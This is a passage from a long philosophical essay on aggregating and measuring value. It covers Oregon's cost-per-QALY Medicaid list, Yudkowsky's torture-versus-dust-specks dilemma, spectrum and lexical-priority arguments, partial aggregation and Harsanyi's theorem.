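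One reader of his post practised something similar by trying to reduce a personal morality to as few principles as possible and looking at where the short version seemed wrong. The reader often decided that the short version was right and the original morality needed to change. Yudkowsky's evidence cannot rule out that the short version is right, because it concerns what people want. *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can settle the question without first settling what makes anything valuable. Hedonists and their critics can agree about what a pleasure-maximising machine would do to the world and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

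### Many parts, a complicated rule and a single number

People in this debate tend to conflate three claims: that value has many components, that the rule for combining them is complicated, and, most radically, that the result cannot be a single number.

The first claim does not imply the second, because adding up a hundred components is still a very simple rule. The first two do not imply the third either. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged a position by combining about 8,000 features into one score.

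Adding up scores and taking the lowest score can rank the same worlds differently, and multiplying the scores can produce a third ranking. Suppose three worlds receive marks out of ten for freedom, happiness and beauty:

| World | Freedom | Happiness | Beauty | Sum | Lowest mark | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 144 |

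Adding the marks puts World A first, comparing the lowest marks puts B first, and multiplying the marks puts C first, even though everyone agrees on how free, happy and beautiful each world is. The ranking by sum also depends on the scale used for each value. If the judges had marked beauty out of 100, multiplying every beauty mark by ten, B would have the largest sum, but C would still have the largest product.

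The choice of rule also determines how fragile value is. A machine that ignored beauty might produce a world with marks of 10, 10 and 0. Adding the marks gives that world 20 of a possible 30 points, while multiplying them or taking the lowest gives it zero. Omitting a component destroys nearly all the value only if nothing else counts without it, as with a factor in a product. Consciousness is plausibly such a component, since a happy life that nobody experiences is hardly a life. Boredom is a harder case, because a universe that repeats one wonderful moment still contains that moment. Yudkowsky himself says that some losses would leave part of the value intact. Mathematical work on imperfect measures addresses the separate question of whether a machine that ignores a component will drive it to zero.

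### The price implied by a choice

People's decisions put a price on safety, even though they often say it has none. Baker (1999), in lecture notes on health economics, mentions American road junctions, where cars may usually turn across a crossing while people are walking on it. Stopping traffic in every direction would be safer, but presumably it would cost too much for the deaths it prevented. A road agency that builds safety barriers at $2 million per life saved but rejects them at $10 million has implicitly valued a life at somewhere between those figures.

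Putting a single explicit figure on the value of a life can save lives. Suppose one government department spends $10 million for every life it saves, while another rejects projects that would save lives for $1 million each. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save ten. The original budget was therefore a mistake, even if life and money are not alike. But this example compares lives only with other lives, so it doesn't show how much money, freedom or beauty a life is worth.

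People's choices can also imply contradictory prices when the same trade-off is presented in different ways. Baron and Ubel's *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (2001) describes an experiment with two highway safety programmes. One would save 100 lives for $55 million and the other 30 lives for $12 million. Most participants chose the larger programme, which implies that 70 additional lives were worth at least $43 million to them, or about $614,000 each. When similar participants were asked how many lives the larger programme would have to save to be just as attractive as the smaller one, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that a life was worth less than about $614,000 to them.

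### When neither option is better

Some philosophers argue that certain goods have no exchange rate between them. Joseph Raz gave a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a musician may judge, after careful thought, that neither is better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the choice. But an extra $500 a year for the lawyer may not settle it. Raz calls such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

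No single number can represent this judgement. If neither career scores higher, their scores are equal, so any improvement to the first puts it ahead. The best-known theorem in favour of maximising expected utility avoids this problem by assuming that a person can rank any two options.

Raz concluded that reason does not settle such choices and leaves people free to make them. Ruth Chang thinks the options can still be compared. She asks whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Mozart was more creative than a hopelessly bad painter. If that painter becomes more creative by tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one tiny step makes the comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal. She says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth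 relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Defenders of a single scale reply that the musician's life may be better or worse than the lawyer's even if the person choosing cannot tell. They also argue that people who leave some options unranked can be led into a loss. Someone might swap the better-paid legal career for music, since music is no worse, and later swap music for the legal career at the original salary, since that is no worse than music. Each swap looks acceptable, but together they cost $500 a year. A person can avoid this loss by remembering earlier choices and refusing any option worse than one they have already given up.

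Numbers can still help compare options without giving each option a single overall score. Suppose teaching scores 8 for time with one's family and 4 for income, and surgery scores 3 and 9. If family time gets 70% of the weight, teaching wins by 6.8 to 4.8, but if it gets 30%, surgery wins by 7.2 to 5.2. Someone who finds both weightings reasonable can say that neither job is better, and a slightly higher salary for teachers won't change that. A third job that scores 3 and 4 loses to both of the others under either weighting, so the calculation still rules out bad options even though it no longer identifies a single best one.

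*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) applies the idea to machines. Tasioulas, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, is arguing against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in his view assumes that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences. Tasioulas thinks that hard decisions often have several acceptable answers and no best one. If so, a program that always gives one answer as the best is wrong in those cases, and leaving the decision to people preserves their freedom to shape their own lives. In his example, research that treats a bail decision as a forecast of whether the accused will flee or reoffend leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the effect of prison on the accused's family, so some disagreements between judges that look like errors may be legitimate.

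His other objections concern preferences themselves. Some preferences come from prejudice, false information or adjustment to oppression, and a theory that takes preferences as the final measure of value provides no basis for criticising them. One can patch the theory by counting only the preferences that people would have if they were well informed and free, but then nobody can observe the quantity being maximised, and somebody has to judge which preferences qualify. Tasioulas also asks why the theory would not justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. This is an objection to adding up value across people, and it would be just as serious if everybody agreed on what to measure.

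### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon tried to do for medicine what these philosophers doubt is possible. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Medicaid then refused a bone marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, which caused a public outcry. Baker writes that politicians began looking for a defensible way to decide what to cover. They planned to extend Medicaid from about 130,000 people to 210,000 and to pay for fewer kinds of treatment. Officials would rank every treatment by its cost-effectiveness and cover those at the top of the list, stopping where the expected spending reached the budget.

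*Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) had already set out the basic method, which divides the net cost of a treatment by its net benefit to health and adjusts life expectancy for quality of life. The usual unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. A year of illness or disability falls in between, at a value based on surveys of the public. Oregon gave 0.747 to a year with chronic pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness. Its formula was:

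Cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ [(*Q*₁ − *Q*₀) × years the benefit lasts]

*Q*₁ and *Q*₀ are the expected values of the patient's quality of life with and without the treatment.

In May 1990 the state's Health Services Commission had a draft list of about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. David Hadorn, a physician who advised the commission, published some of the inputs in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1991:

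| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality | Years | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $123 |

The inputs are rounded, so the results differ slightly from the state's figures, such as the $122 that Baker gives for the appendix operation. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which the pregnancy grows outside the womb, can both kill without treatment. The formula nevertheless ranked a dental cap level with surgery for ectopic pregnancy and slightly ahead of removing an appendix. The appendix operation ranked lower because it produced about 146 times as much health as the cap but cost about 151 times as much.

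The commission abandoned the list without even sending it to the legislature, according to Baron and Ubel.

### David Eddy's defence

David Eddy, a physician and expert on medical decisions, defended the method in *JAMA* that October. He pointed out that critics who thought the ranking absurd were comparing one tooth with one life, when the real alternative to one operation for ectopic pregnancy was capping 105 teeth. He also argued, in Baker's summary, that a method which always agreed with people's prior opinions would be useless. Both points are fair, but the first will not satisfy somebody who objects to adding small benefits together and would refuse to let a woman die for any number of teeth.

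According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter of reply in *JAMA*, Eddy blamed errors in the costs, imprecise descriptions of states of health, the omission of some important values, and the misuse of a particular method. The figures for dental caps show how much the data matter. If a cap had cost $200, its cost per QALY would have been $625, and it would have ranked far below the appendix operation. At the original cost, if the gain in quality had been 0.01 instead of 0.08, the cost per QALY would have been about $950.

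The 0.08 is suspect. Baron and Ubel report a survey that asked people to rate life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which hurts mildly once a month, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). The average answer was 92. Taken literally, this makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death, so curing about a dozen cysts would do as much good as saving a life, which few people believe. The error is small on a 100-point scale, but dividing a low cost by an inflated benefit can move a trivial treatment up the list.

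However, better data would not always have helped Oregon. Economists often discount future benefits, counting a year of health now as worth more than a year of health later. Eddy had used a rate of 5% a year in a study of cervical screening, but Oregon did not discount. Applying 5% to Hadorn's inputs raises the appendix operation to about $330 per QALY and the dental cap to only about $135, because most of the benefit of surviving appendicitis comes decades later. Discounting would therefore have made the list look much worse. The right discount rate is a judgement about value, so no survey of costs or symptoms can determine it.

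Hadorn drew the opposite conclusion from Eddy, that the list failed because cost-effectiveness itself ignores the rule of rescue. The ethicist Albert Jonsen introduced that term in 1986 for the powerful impulse to save people in immediate danger regardless of cost. März, Holm and Schlander (2021), in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, describe a continuing dispute over whether the rule is a sound principle or just an impulse. The rule's defenders say that people benefit from living in a society that comes to the rescue. One objection is that people who write coverage policies are deciding for future patients, none of whom is yet an identifiable person in danger.

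Eddy responded that the calculation should include the impulse. If people value knowing that their neighbours will receive life-saving care, he argued, that satisfaction is also a benefit, and surveys should measure it. The values people give can depend heavily on the kind of question a survey asks. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for health, someone may rate a condition at 0.5, which makes curing 100 cases equal to saving 50 lives. The same person may prefer saving 25 lives to curing those 100 cases, which implies a rating above 0.75. Baker doubts that the public could answer the questions Eddy wanted to ask.

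This part of the defence supports the critics more than it seems to. If the formula left out something important, the critics were right about the number Oregon used, though not about every possible number. And if analysts may add a new benefit whenever the public dislikes a result, the ranking loses its power to correct anyone, which was the reason Eddy gave for having it.

Baron and Ubel tested whether the public's dislike of lists like Oregon's was reasonable. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking their costs into account, and then showed each person a ranking based on that person's own ratings. 47 of them still wanted to change it. They tended to move up treatments that were expensive or very beneficial, as if they had stopped paying attention to cost once they saw a list. The tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, so it can explain only a small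 part of the hostility. In a second experiment, participants wanted fewer changes if they had first considered whether each treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. This supports Eddy, since it suggests that some of the discomfort comes from careless ratings.

### What Oregon did next

The Oregon Health Services Commission started again, using the method described in its *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). Members first ranked broad categories of care, drawing on public hearings, community meetings and a telephone survey. They then ranked treatments within each category by net benefit, and finally moved individual items by hand where the result seemed wrong. The commission now placed lifesaving care and maternity care in categories it called essential.

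The federal government, whose permission Oregon needed, rejected the plan in 1992 on the ground that adjusting for quality of life discriminated against disabled people. Under that adjustment, ten extra years count as ten QALYs for a person in full health but only six for someone whose disability has a value of 0.6, so a treatment that saves both lives appears to do more good for the first. Oregon removed the adjustment. This angered Robert Kaplan, who had developed the scale, because the same adjustment had given treatments credit for easing a disability without curing it.

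The federal government approved a revised version of the list in 1993, after more changes by hand. The program covered more than Medicaid had before and saved only about 2%, according to research reported in The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*. The list remained in use for decades as a mixture of scores and judgement. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update* says that no other state uses such a list and that the line between covered and uncovered treatments has not moved since 2012.

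The federal government has told Oregon that by 1 January 2027 it must stop approving or refusing treatments because of their position on the list. It confirmed this in January 2026, according to Oregon Health Authority (2026).

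## Adding small harms to many people against a great harm to one

Some critics would have rejected Oregon's list even with better data, because they would not let a woman die to cap any number of teeth. They object to aggregation, the second step of the procedure. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known test of this step, using numbers so extreme that no one could doubt the size of the total.

### Fifty years of torture or 3^^^3 specks of dust

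Yudkowsky posed the dilemma on Overcoming Bias on 30 October 2007, about three months before he introduced the slogan. He asked whether readers would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye, which would irritate it for a fraction of a second before they blinked it away. Readers were to assume that they would escape both harms themselves.

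The carets stand for arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, two arrows mean doing that repeatedly, and three mean repeating the two-arrow operation. Vladimir_Nesov, in *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation*, works through the steps:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it

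A tower of three threes comes to about 7.6 trillion. Adding a fourth three gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has 81 digits. The full tower has more than seven trillion threes.

Yudkowsky wrote only that he thought the answer was obvious. Most of the readers who replied chose the specks, but the economist Robin Hanson, who founded the blog, chose torture, as Yudkowsky later did. In the comments on *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky explained that he had picked a number large enough to make any calculation unnecessary. He had also ruled out side effects, so the objection that some of the 3^^^3 people will be driving and crash their cars does not apply.

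Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, cites the case to show where "shut up and multiply" leads, and adds that most philosophers would object vehemently. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, calls this misleading because it leaves out the arguments for choosing torture. The article also names three philosophers who accept the conclusion but are not utilitarians.

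### The assumptions that force the answer

Three assumptions are enough to make the specks worse:

1. A speck in the eye is bad, if only slightly.
2. How bad it is for one person does not depend on what happens to people far away.
3. Torture is only a finite number of times worse than a speck.

Let *s* be the badness of one speck and *T* the badness of the torture. Under the second assumption, specks in the eyes of *N* people have a total badness of *N* × *s*. Under the third assumption, *T* ÷ *s* is finite, so the specks are worse than the torture whenever *N* exceeds it.

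A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post, *How bad is the torture option?*, estimates *T* ÷ *s*. The reader supposes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 (2^19) times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, or about 16 billion such moments. (The comment gives one and a half billion, apparently because the reader forgot to multiply by ten.) On these figures, the torture is as bad as roughly 8 quadrillion specks, or one for each person on a million planets as populous as Earth. The pain scale is a guess, but 3^^^3 specks would still be worse than the torture even if the scale were wrong by a factor of a trillion trillion.

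Some of Yudkowsky's readers denied the first assumption and said that a speck is too trivial to count at all. This does not resolve the problem, because a defender of aggregation can replace the speck with a stubbed toe, which is certainly bad. Most people will still refuse to have anyone tortured to prevent stubbed toes.

### From torture to specks in small steps

The spectrum argument reaches the same conclusion without assigning a number to any pain. It starts with one person being tortured, then compares this with very slightly less intense torture inflicted on 100,000 times as many people. Most people agree that the second case is worse. If the same change is repeated until each person's pain is no greater than that of a speck, an enormous number of specks turns out to be worse than the original torture.

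Bentham's Bulldog identifies two premises. The first, Replacement, is that making a pain a tiny bit milder while giving it to 100,000 times as many people always makes things worse. The second, Transitivity, is that whenever one outcome is worse than another, it is also worse than everything that the other one is worse than.

The article illustrates the argument with hot water. If putting one person in water at 200 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit, so a little below boiling) is torture, it is surely worse to put 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again to put 10,000 people in water at 199.98. Eventually the water is only mildly uncomfortable, but a very large number of people are in it. Cooling the water by 100 degrees takes 10,000 steps of 0.01 degrees, and multiplying the number of people by 100 at each step gives a final number of 100 to the power 10,000, or 10^20,000.

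Someone might need a much smaller increase to agree that things had got worse, and the final number depends heavily on it:

| Number of victims multiplied at each step by | People in the coolest water |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^20,000 |
| 2 | about 10^3,010 |
| 1.01 | about 10^43 |
| 1.001 | about 22,000 |

The argument shows that anyone who thinks some finite increase would be enough at every step must accept that some finite number is enough at the end, and 3^^^3 is larger than any number in the table. It does not show which of these rates is right.

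Yudkowsky used a version of the argument in "Circular Altruism", comparing fifty years of torture for one person with torture one second shorter for a googol (10^100) people. Removing all fifty years one second at a time takes about 1.6 billion steps, each multiplying the number of victims by a googol, so the total reaches roughly 10 to the power 160 billion. That is far fewer than the googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) of people who get specks in this version.

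A critic would naturally reject Replacement, perhaps by saying that at some intensity, one person's pain is worse than any number of slightly milder pains. Bentham's Bulldog answers by varying how long the pain lasts, starting with a ten-minute pain at the critical intensity and replacing it with 100,000 equally intense pains that each last a second less. Shortening the pains this way to one second takes 599 steps and produces 10^2,995 victims. Each one-second pain is then replaced with ten minutes of pain at the slightly lower intensity. If every change makes things worse, some number of the milder pains is worse than the original pain. To avoid this conclusion, the critic has to say that at least one change doesn't make things worse, whether it shortens each pain by a second and multiplies the victims by 100,000 or makes each pain 600 times longer and imperceptibly milder.

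Many readers were unconvinced, and *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replied to them two days later. One reader compared pain with radiation, in which a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot dislodge an electron but a single gamma ray can. The reader argued that specks and torture likewise activate different nerves and brain circuits, so no number of specks adds up to agony. That is true, but the claim is that the specks would be worse overall, just as a thousand broken legs are worse than one even though no leg hurts more. The change of nerve fibres does not create a sharp boundary in water temperature either, because nerves that signal burning fire only weakly at the temperature where they start.

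### Tiny risks of a terrible harm

The article takes another argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), which criticises theories on which some reasons have infinitely greater weight than others. Suppose one could either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or have a one-in-*N* chance of preventing one person's torture. For *N* the article uses Rayo's number, which is vastly larger than 3^^^3. Preventing the stubbed toes seems clearly better, since the other option will almost certainly achieve nothing.

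Now suppose that *N* galaxies each contain an Earth where someone faces this choice. The galaxies do not affect one another, so what happens in one should not change which option is better in another. Preventing the stubbed toes is therefore better in every galaxy, and the article concludes that it is also better overall. Choosing the other option in every galaxy would give *N* chances of one in *N*, which would prevent one torture on average. If the article's conclusion is right, preventing enough stubbed toes is better than preventing one torture.

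With a one-in-*N* chance of preventing a case of torture in each of *N* galaxies, there is a 37% probability of preventing none. Ten times as many galaxies would raise the probability of preventing at least one above 99.99%, which fixes that part of the argument. A critic can still refuse to infer that what is better in each galaxy is better in all of them together. Somebody who thinks that no number of small harms amounts to a great one will find this inference as doubtful as aggregation itself.

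In "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997), the American philosopher Alastair Norcross used everyday examples to defend the view that relieving enough mild headaches could outweigh saving a life. He pointed out that governments could save lives by lowering speed limits, but few people think it wrong to accept some extra deaths for the convenience of faster travel. People also drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. If each trip carried a one-in-ten-million risk of death, a billion trips would cure a billion headaches and kill about 100 people.

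Everyone who makes such a trip takes a small risk for their own benefit, which is a reason to treat it differently from choosing a victim so that others benefit. Norcross's examples show that people accept deaths for the sake of many small gains when they share the risk. Whether this also justifies torturing one person depends on whether it matters morally that everyone who shared the risk had a chance of avoiding the harm.

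### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin, another American philosopher, accepts every step of the spectrum argument but denies its conclusion. He holds that how good an outcome is may depend on which outcome it is compared with. On his view, the number of victims decides which outcome is worse when two pains are almost equally intense, but doesn't matter when one pain is torture and the other is trivial. Each comparison along the spectrum can therefore be correct even though the last outcome is better than the first.

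Temkin's view explains why every step seems right, but no utility function can represent it. If A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the number assigned to A would have to be higher than itself, so someone who agrees with Temkin cannot fix the formula by choosing better values.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that the view breaks a simple rule for combining outcomes. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, and compare having A and B together with having B and C together. The first pair is better if we match A with B and B with C, but the second is better if we match B with B and A with C. People with such preferences may also pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started, which is the standard "money pump" objection.

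Rejecting transitivity may not remove the sharp boundary that makes Replacement so hard to deny. The article cites an argument by the philosopher Theron Pummer, who compares each pain on the spectrum directly with the original torture. Putting enough people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse than putting one person in water at 200, but giving specks to any number of people is not. Somewhere in between, a tiny reduction in pain means that the torture can no longer be outweighed, however many people suffer the lesser pain. Temkin's view therefore also has a sharp boundary, though no single step on the spectrum has to make things better.

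### A threshold between kinds of harm

Another reply keeps transitivity and puts some harms in a higher class than others. On this view, torture has lexical priority over specks. One compares outcomes by torture first and considers specks only if there is a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky objects that ties never occur. Every act slightly changes the probability of something terrible, so the higher class would settle every decision. He compares this with Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot's first law is to protect human beings, its second is to obey orders and its third is to protect itself. The computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that if the first law had strict priority, the other two would never affect what a robot did, because there would always be some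 slight risk to a human being.

Huemer argues that ignoring small risks leads to paradoxes. Suppose we may ignore any risk of torture below 1%. Two acts that each carry an independent risk of 0.6% are allowed separately, but doing both creates a risk of about 1.2%, so a plan to do both is forbidden. Requiring certainty instead would make the higher class irrelevant, because almost no act is certain to cause or prevent torture. Defenders have proposed decision theories with separate scales of value and a minimum level of risk. These theories can give small harms some influence again, but defenders must explain how to divide a long course of action into separate risks.

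The Center for Reducing Suffering, which discusses lexical views sympathetically, disputes that they would require people to devote all their resources to a narrow range of actions against extreme suffering. One possible reason is that broad improvements such as stable government and better medicine may be among the best ways to prevent such suffering. A lexical view would then be less strange in practice, but a headache would still matter only if curing it helped to prevent something much worse.

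The threshold is also hard to place. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the idea that its position could be vague, arguing that a pain is either infinitely bad or not. Defenders can claim a smaller jump, however. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a gradual series from torture to specks can keep transitivity if, at some point, *enough* cases of one pain are worse than any number of cases of the next. For example, it could take a billion people in water at 150 degrees, rather than just one, to outweigh any number at 149.99. This is easier to believe, but the total badness of the milder pain must then have an upper limit.

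### A total that levels off

If the first dust speck has a badness of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, infinitely many specks have a total badness of 2. The torture can easily be worse than that. Counting harms this way means rejecting the assumption that one person's harm counts the same whatever happens to distant people.

Even if the badness of specks grows more slowly than their number, enough specks will be worse than the torture unless their total badness has a limit. Suppose it rose with their number to the power 0.32, as people's concern about deaths in wars does, and torture were 8 quadrillion times as bad as one speck. Then about 10^50 specks would be worse than the torture. That is far more than 8 quadrillion, but still tiny compared with 3^^^3.

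A limit on how bad many harms can be in total has strange results when the harms are serious. Suppose that each death counted for one millionth less than the death before it. No massacre could then be more than a million times as bad as the first death, and the billionth death would count for less than 10^-434 times as much as the first. Someone choosing between a small injury to one person and one more death in a catastrophe that had already killed a billion people would have to prefer the death.

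Limiting only the total badness of trivial harms avoids this case, but the spectrum argument brings it back. Specks would have a low limit, slightly worse pains a slightly higher one, and so on through burns and broken bones. For transitivity to hold, the limits have to begin among pains well above trivial. This version at least has the advantage that Replacement fails only once the number of victims is already huge, where people's judgements about the steps are least reliable.

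Another argument for a limit is that 3^^^3 different people could not exist. There are only so many ways to arrange the matter in a human brain, so most of the people in Yudkowsky's example would have to be exact copies of one another. If copies having the same experience add no further harm, the total stops growing. This may be a good objection to 3^^^3, but it doesn't apply to the estimate of 8 quadrillion, since that many people could all be different.

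### Comparing people one at a time

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon approaches the question through what people can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without stopping the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

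His reason is that only an individual can object to a principle. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. Nobody suffers the combined disappointment of all the viewers, so nobody can raise it as an objection. Someone who accepts this can choose the specks without a theory of how bad they are in total.

Comparing only the strongest individual objections is harder to defend when the harms are closer in size. If rescuers can either save one person's life or prevent a million people from becoming paralysed, the person who would die has the strongest objection, so the comparison favours saving that person. But letting a million people become paralysed seems wrong. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equal harms and suggests that some lesser harms may be serious enough to count against greater ones.

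Alex Voorhoeve developed this suggestion into a rule in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). A person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. One then adds up the claims that count and helps the group with the largest total. To decide what is strong enough, Voorhoeve asks whether a person could permissibly avoid the lesser harm to themselves instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. A person may perhaps let a stranger die to keep their own legs, but may not do so to avoid a headache. Philosophers call such views limited or partial aggregation.

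The rule matches common judgements about both Jones and the paralysed million, but it makes choices depend on which options are available. Suppose rescuers can help only one of three groups: one person who will die, 1,000 people who will each lose a leg, or a million who will each lose a toe. Suppose also that losing a leg is serious enough to count against a death, and losing a toe against losing a leg, but losing a toe does not count against a death. With all three options available, the toes do not count and the rescuers should save the legs. If saving the life becomes impossible, the toes count again, and their greater number may now outweigh the legs. Removing an option the rescuers would not have chosen can therefore change their choice between the other two. Voorhoeve accepts this because he thinks a claim's relevance depends partly on which claims it competes with.

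Risk makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose one known person will die without help, but the money needed to save them could instead reduce the risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of a million people, saving about 100 lives. If we judge each person's claim by their prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), a one-in-10,000 reduction may be too slight to count against a life, so the rule favours the known person. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) objects that this gives too much priority to identified people over statistical ones. It also rejects the *ex post* view, which considers how the harms would turn out, arguing that it fails to respect the separateness of persons. The paper still keeps partial aggregation and looks for a different account of people's claims under risk.

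### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

A comment under *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* offers a test based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Someone about to be born, not knowing who they will be, chooses between a world where one of a trillion people is tortured and a world where all trillion get a speck. The commenter also argues that no single mind feels the sum of the specks, and expects the test to favour the specks. It may do so with a trillion people. If torture is as bad as 8 quadrillion specks, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is as bad as about 8,000 specks. But with 3^^^3 people, the chance of being the victim is far smaller than the risk of torture or worse that anyone takes by leaving the house.

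John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, used a similar device to support utilitarianism, and in 1955 he proved a theorem that does not need it. The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility.
2. The moral ranking of gambles obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the moral ranking treats them as equal, and if everyone prefers one, it ranks that one higher.

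It follows that the moral ranking orders options by a weighted sum of the individual utilities: *W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose someone who cares about equality adds the square roots of two people's utilities, so that gains to the worse off count for more. One option gives both people a utility of 36 for certain. The other is a coin toss that gives both 100 or both 0. Its expected utility is 50 each, so both people prefer it. But the formula scores the certain option at 6 + 6 = 12 and the coin toss at 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10. It therefore ranks the certain option higher against both people's preference, even though the two end up equal to each other under either option.

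The premises give a strong argument about the dust specks. If everyone would rather face a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture than get a speck for certain, then by the third premise, a lottery that picks one person to torture is better than specks for all. The lottery always ends with one person tortured, and if it makes no moral difference who that is, all its results are equally bad. The second premise then implies that each result is as bad as the lottery, so torturing one person is better than giving 3^^^3 people specks.

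The theorem does not prove that everyone's utility should have the same weight, which requires a further argument for impartiality and some way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The numbers being added represent each person's choices among gambles, and the theorem does not prove that they measure well-being. If a cautious person's numbers equal the square root of their well-being, adding them does not give total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark made this objection to reading the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism.

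Critics also question the second premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a benefit can be fairer than just giving it to one of them. Harsanyi's formula scores the two procedures equally if both people have equal weight. One of the standard axioms also rules out infinitely great differences in value, so the theorem assumes there is no lexical threshold and cannot be used to refute somebody who believes in one. The theorem is strongest against people who accept expected utility and respect unanimous preferences but still refuse to add harms across people.

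### More people and greater pleasures

Adding up benefits instead of harms has equally unwelcome results. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that 10 billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 units each, have a total well-being of 1,000 billion units. A population of 1,001 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, has a larger total and therefore counts as better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten years earlier, Robert Nozick had made a related objection with the utility monster, a being that gains far more well-being from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If the monster gains 1,000 units from each meal and a person loses 10 by missing it, the total is largest when the monster eats everything. Both examples rely on the same multiplication that makes the specks count as the worse outcome, though Parfit's uses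 a very large number of people and Nozick's a very large benefit to one individual.

People can accept one of these conclusions without the others. The Repugnant Conclusion involves creating additional people, which Harsanyi's theorem does not cover because it assumes a fixed population. A theory that maximises average well-being avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but still implies that torture is better than specks, since torturing one person lowers the average well-being of 3^^^3 people by less than giving each of them a speck. Giving excellent lives priority over any number of mediocre ones also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but the difficulties return when outcomes are uncertain. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that one such view, Superiority Discounting, leads to what he calls the Preposterous Conclusion, that near-certain hell for any number of people can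 be better than near-certain heaven for any number.

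## Weighting outcomes by their probability

In Yudkowsky's dilemma about torture and dust specks, the outcome of each choice is certain. Most real decisions involve chance, which the third step of the procedure handles by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. There are good arguments for this when the probabilities are moderate, but some of those arguments also lead to bizarre choices when there is a tiny chance of an enormously valuable outcome.

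### The long run and the single choice

The simplest argument is that choosing the option with the higher expected value saves more people over many choices. If rescuers had to choose a thousand times between saving 400 people for certain and gambling on saving 500, always gambling would save about 450,000 people, while always playing safe would save 400,000. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles is almost certainly close to the expected value, so the cautious policy has practically no chance of doing better.

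A reader of "Circular Altruism" asked in 2008 why someone making a one-off choice should pick the option that does best over repeated trials. It is a good question, since someone who chooses once will save 500 people or nobody, never the average of 450. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky says that the long-run and short-run answers always agree, and that thinking about the long run just helps prompt the right intuition. The answers do agree for someone who already multiplies outcomes by their probabilities, but the reader was asking why anyone should do that.

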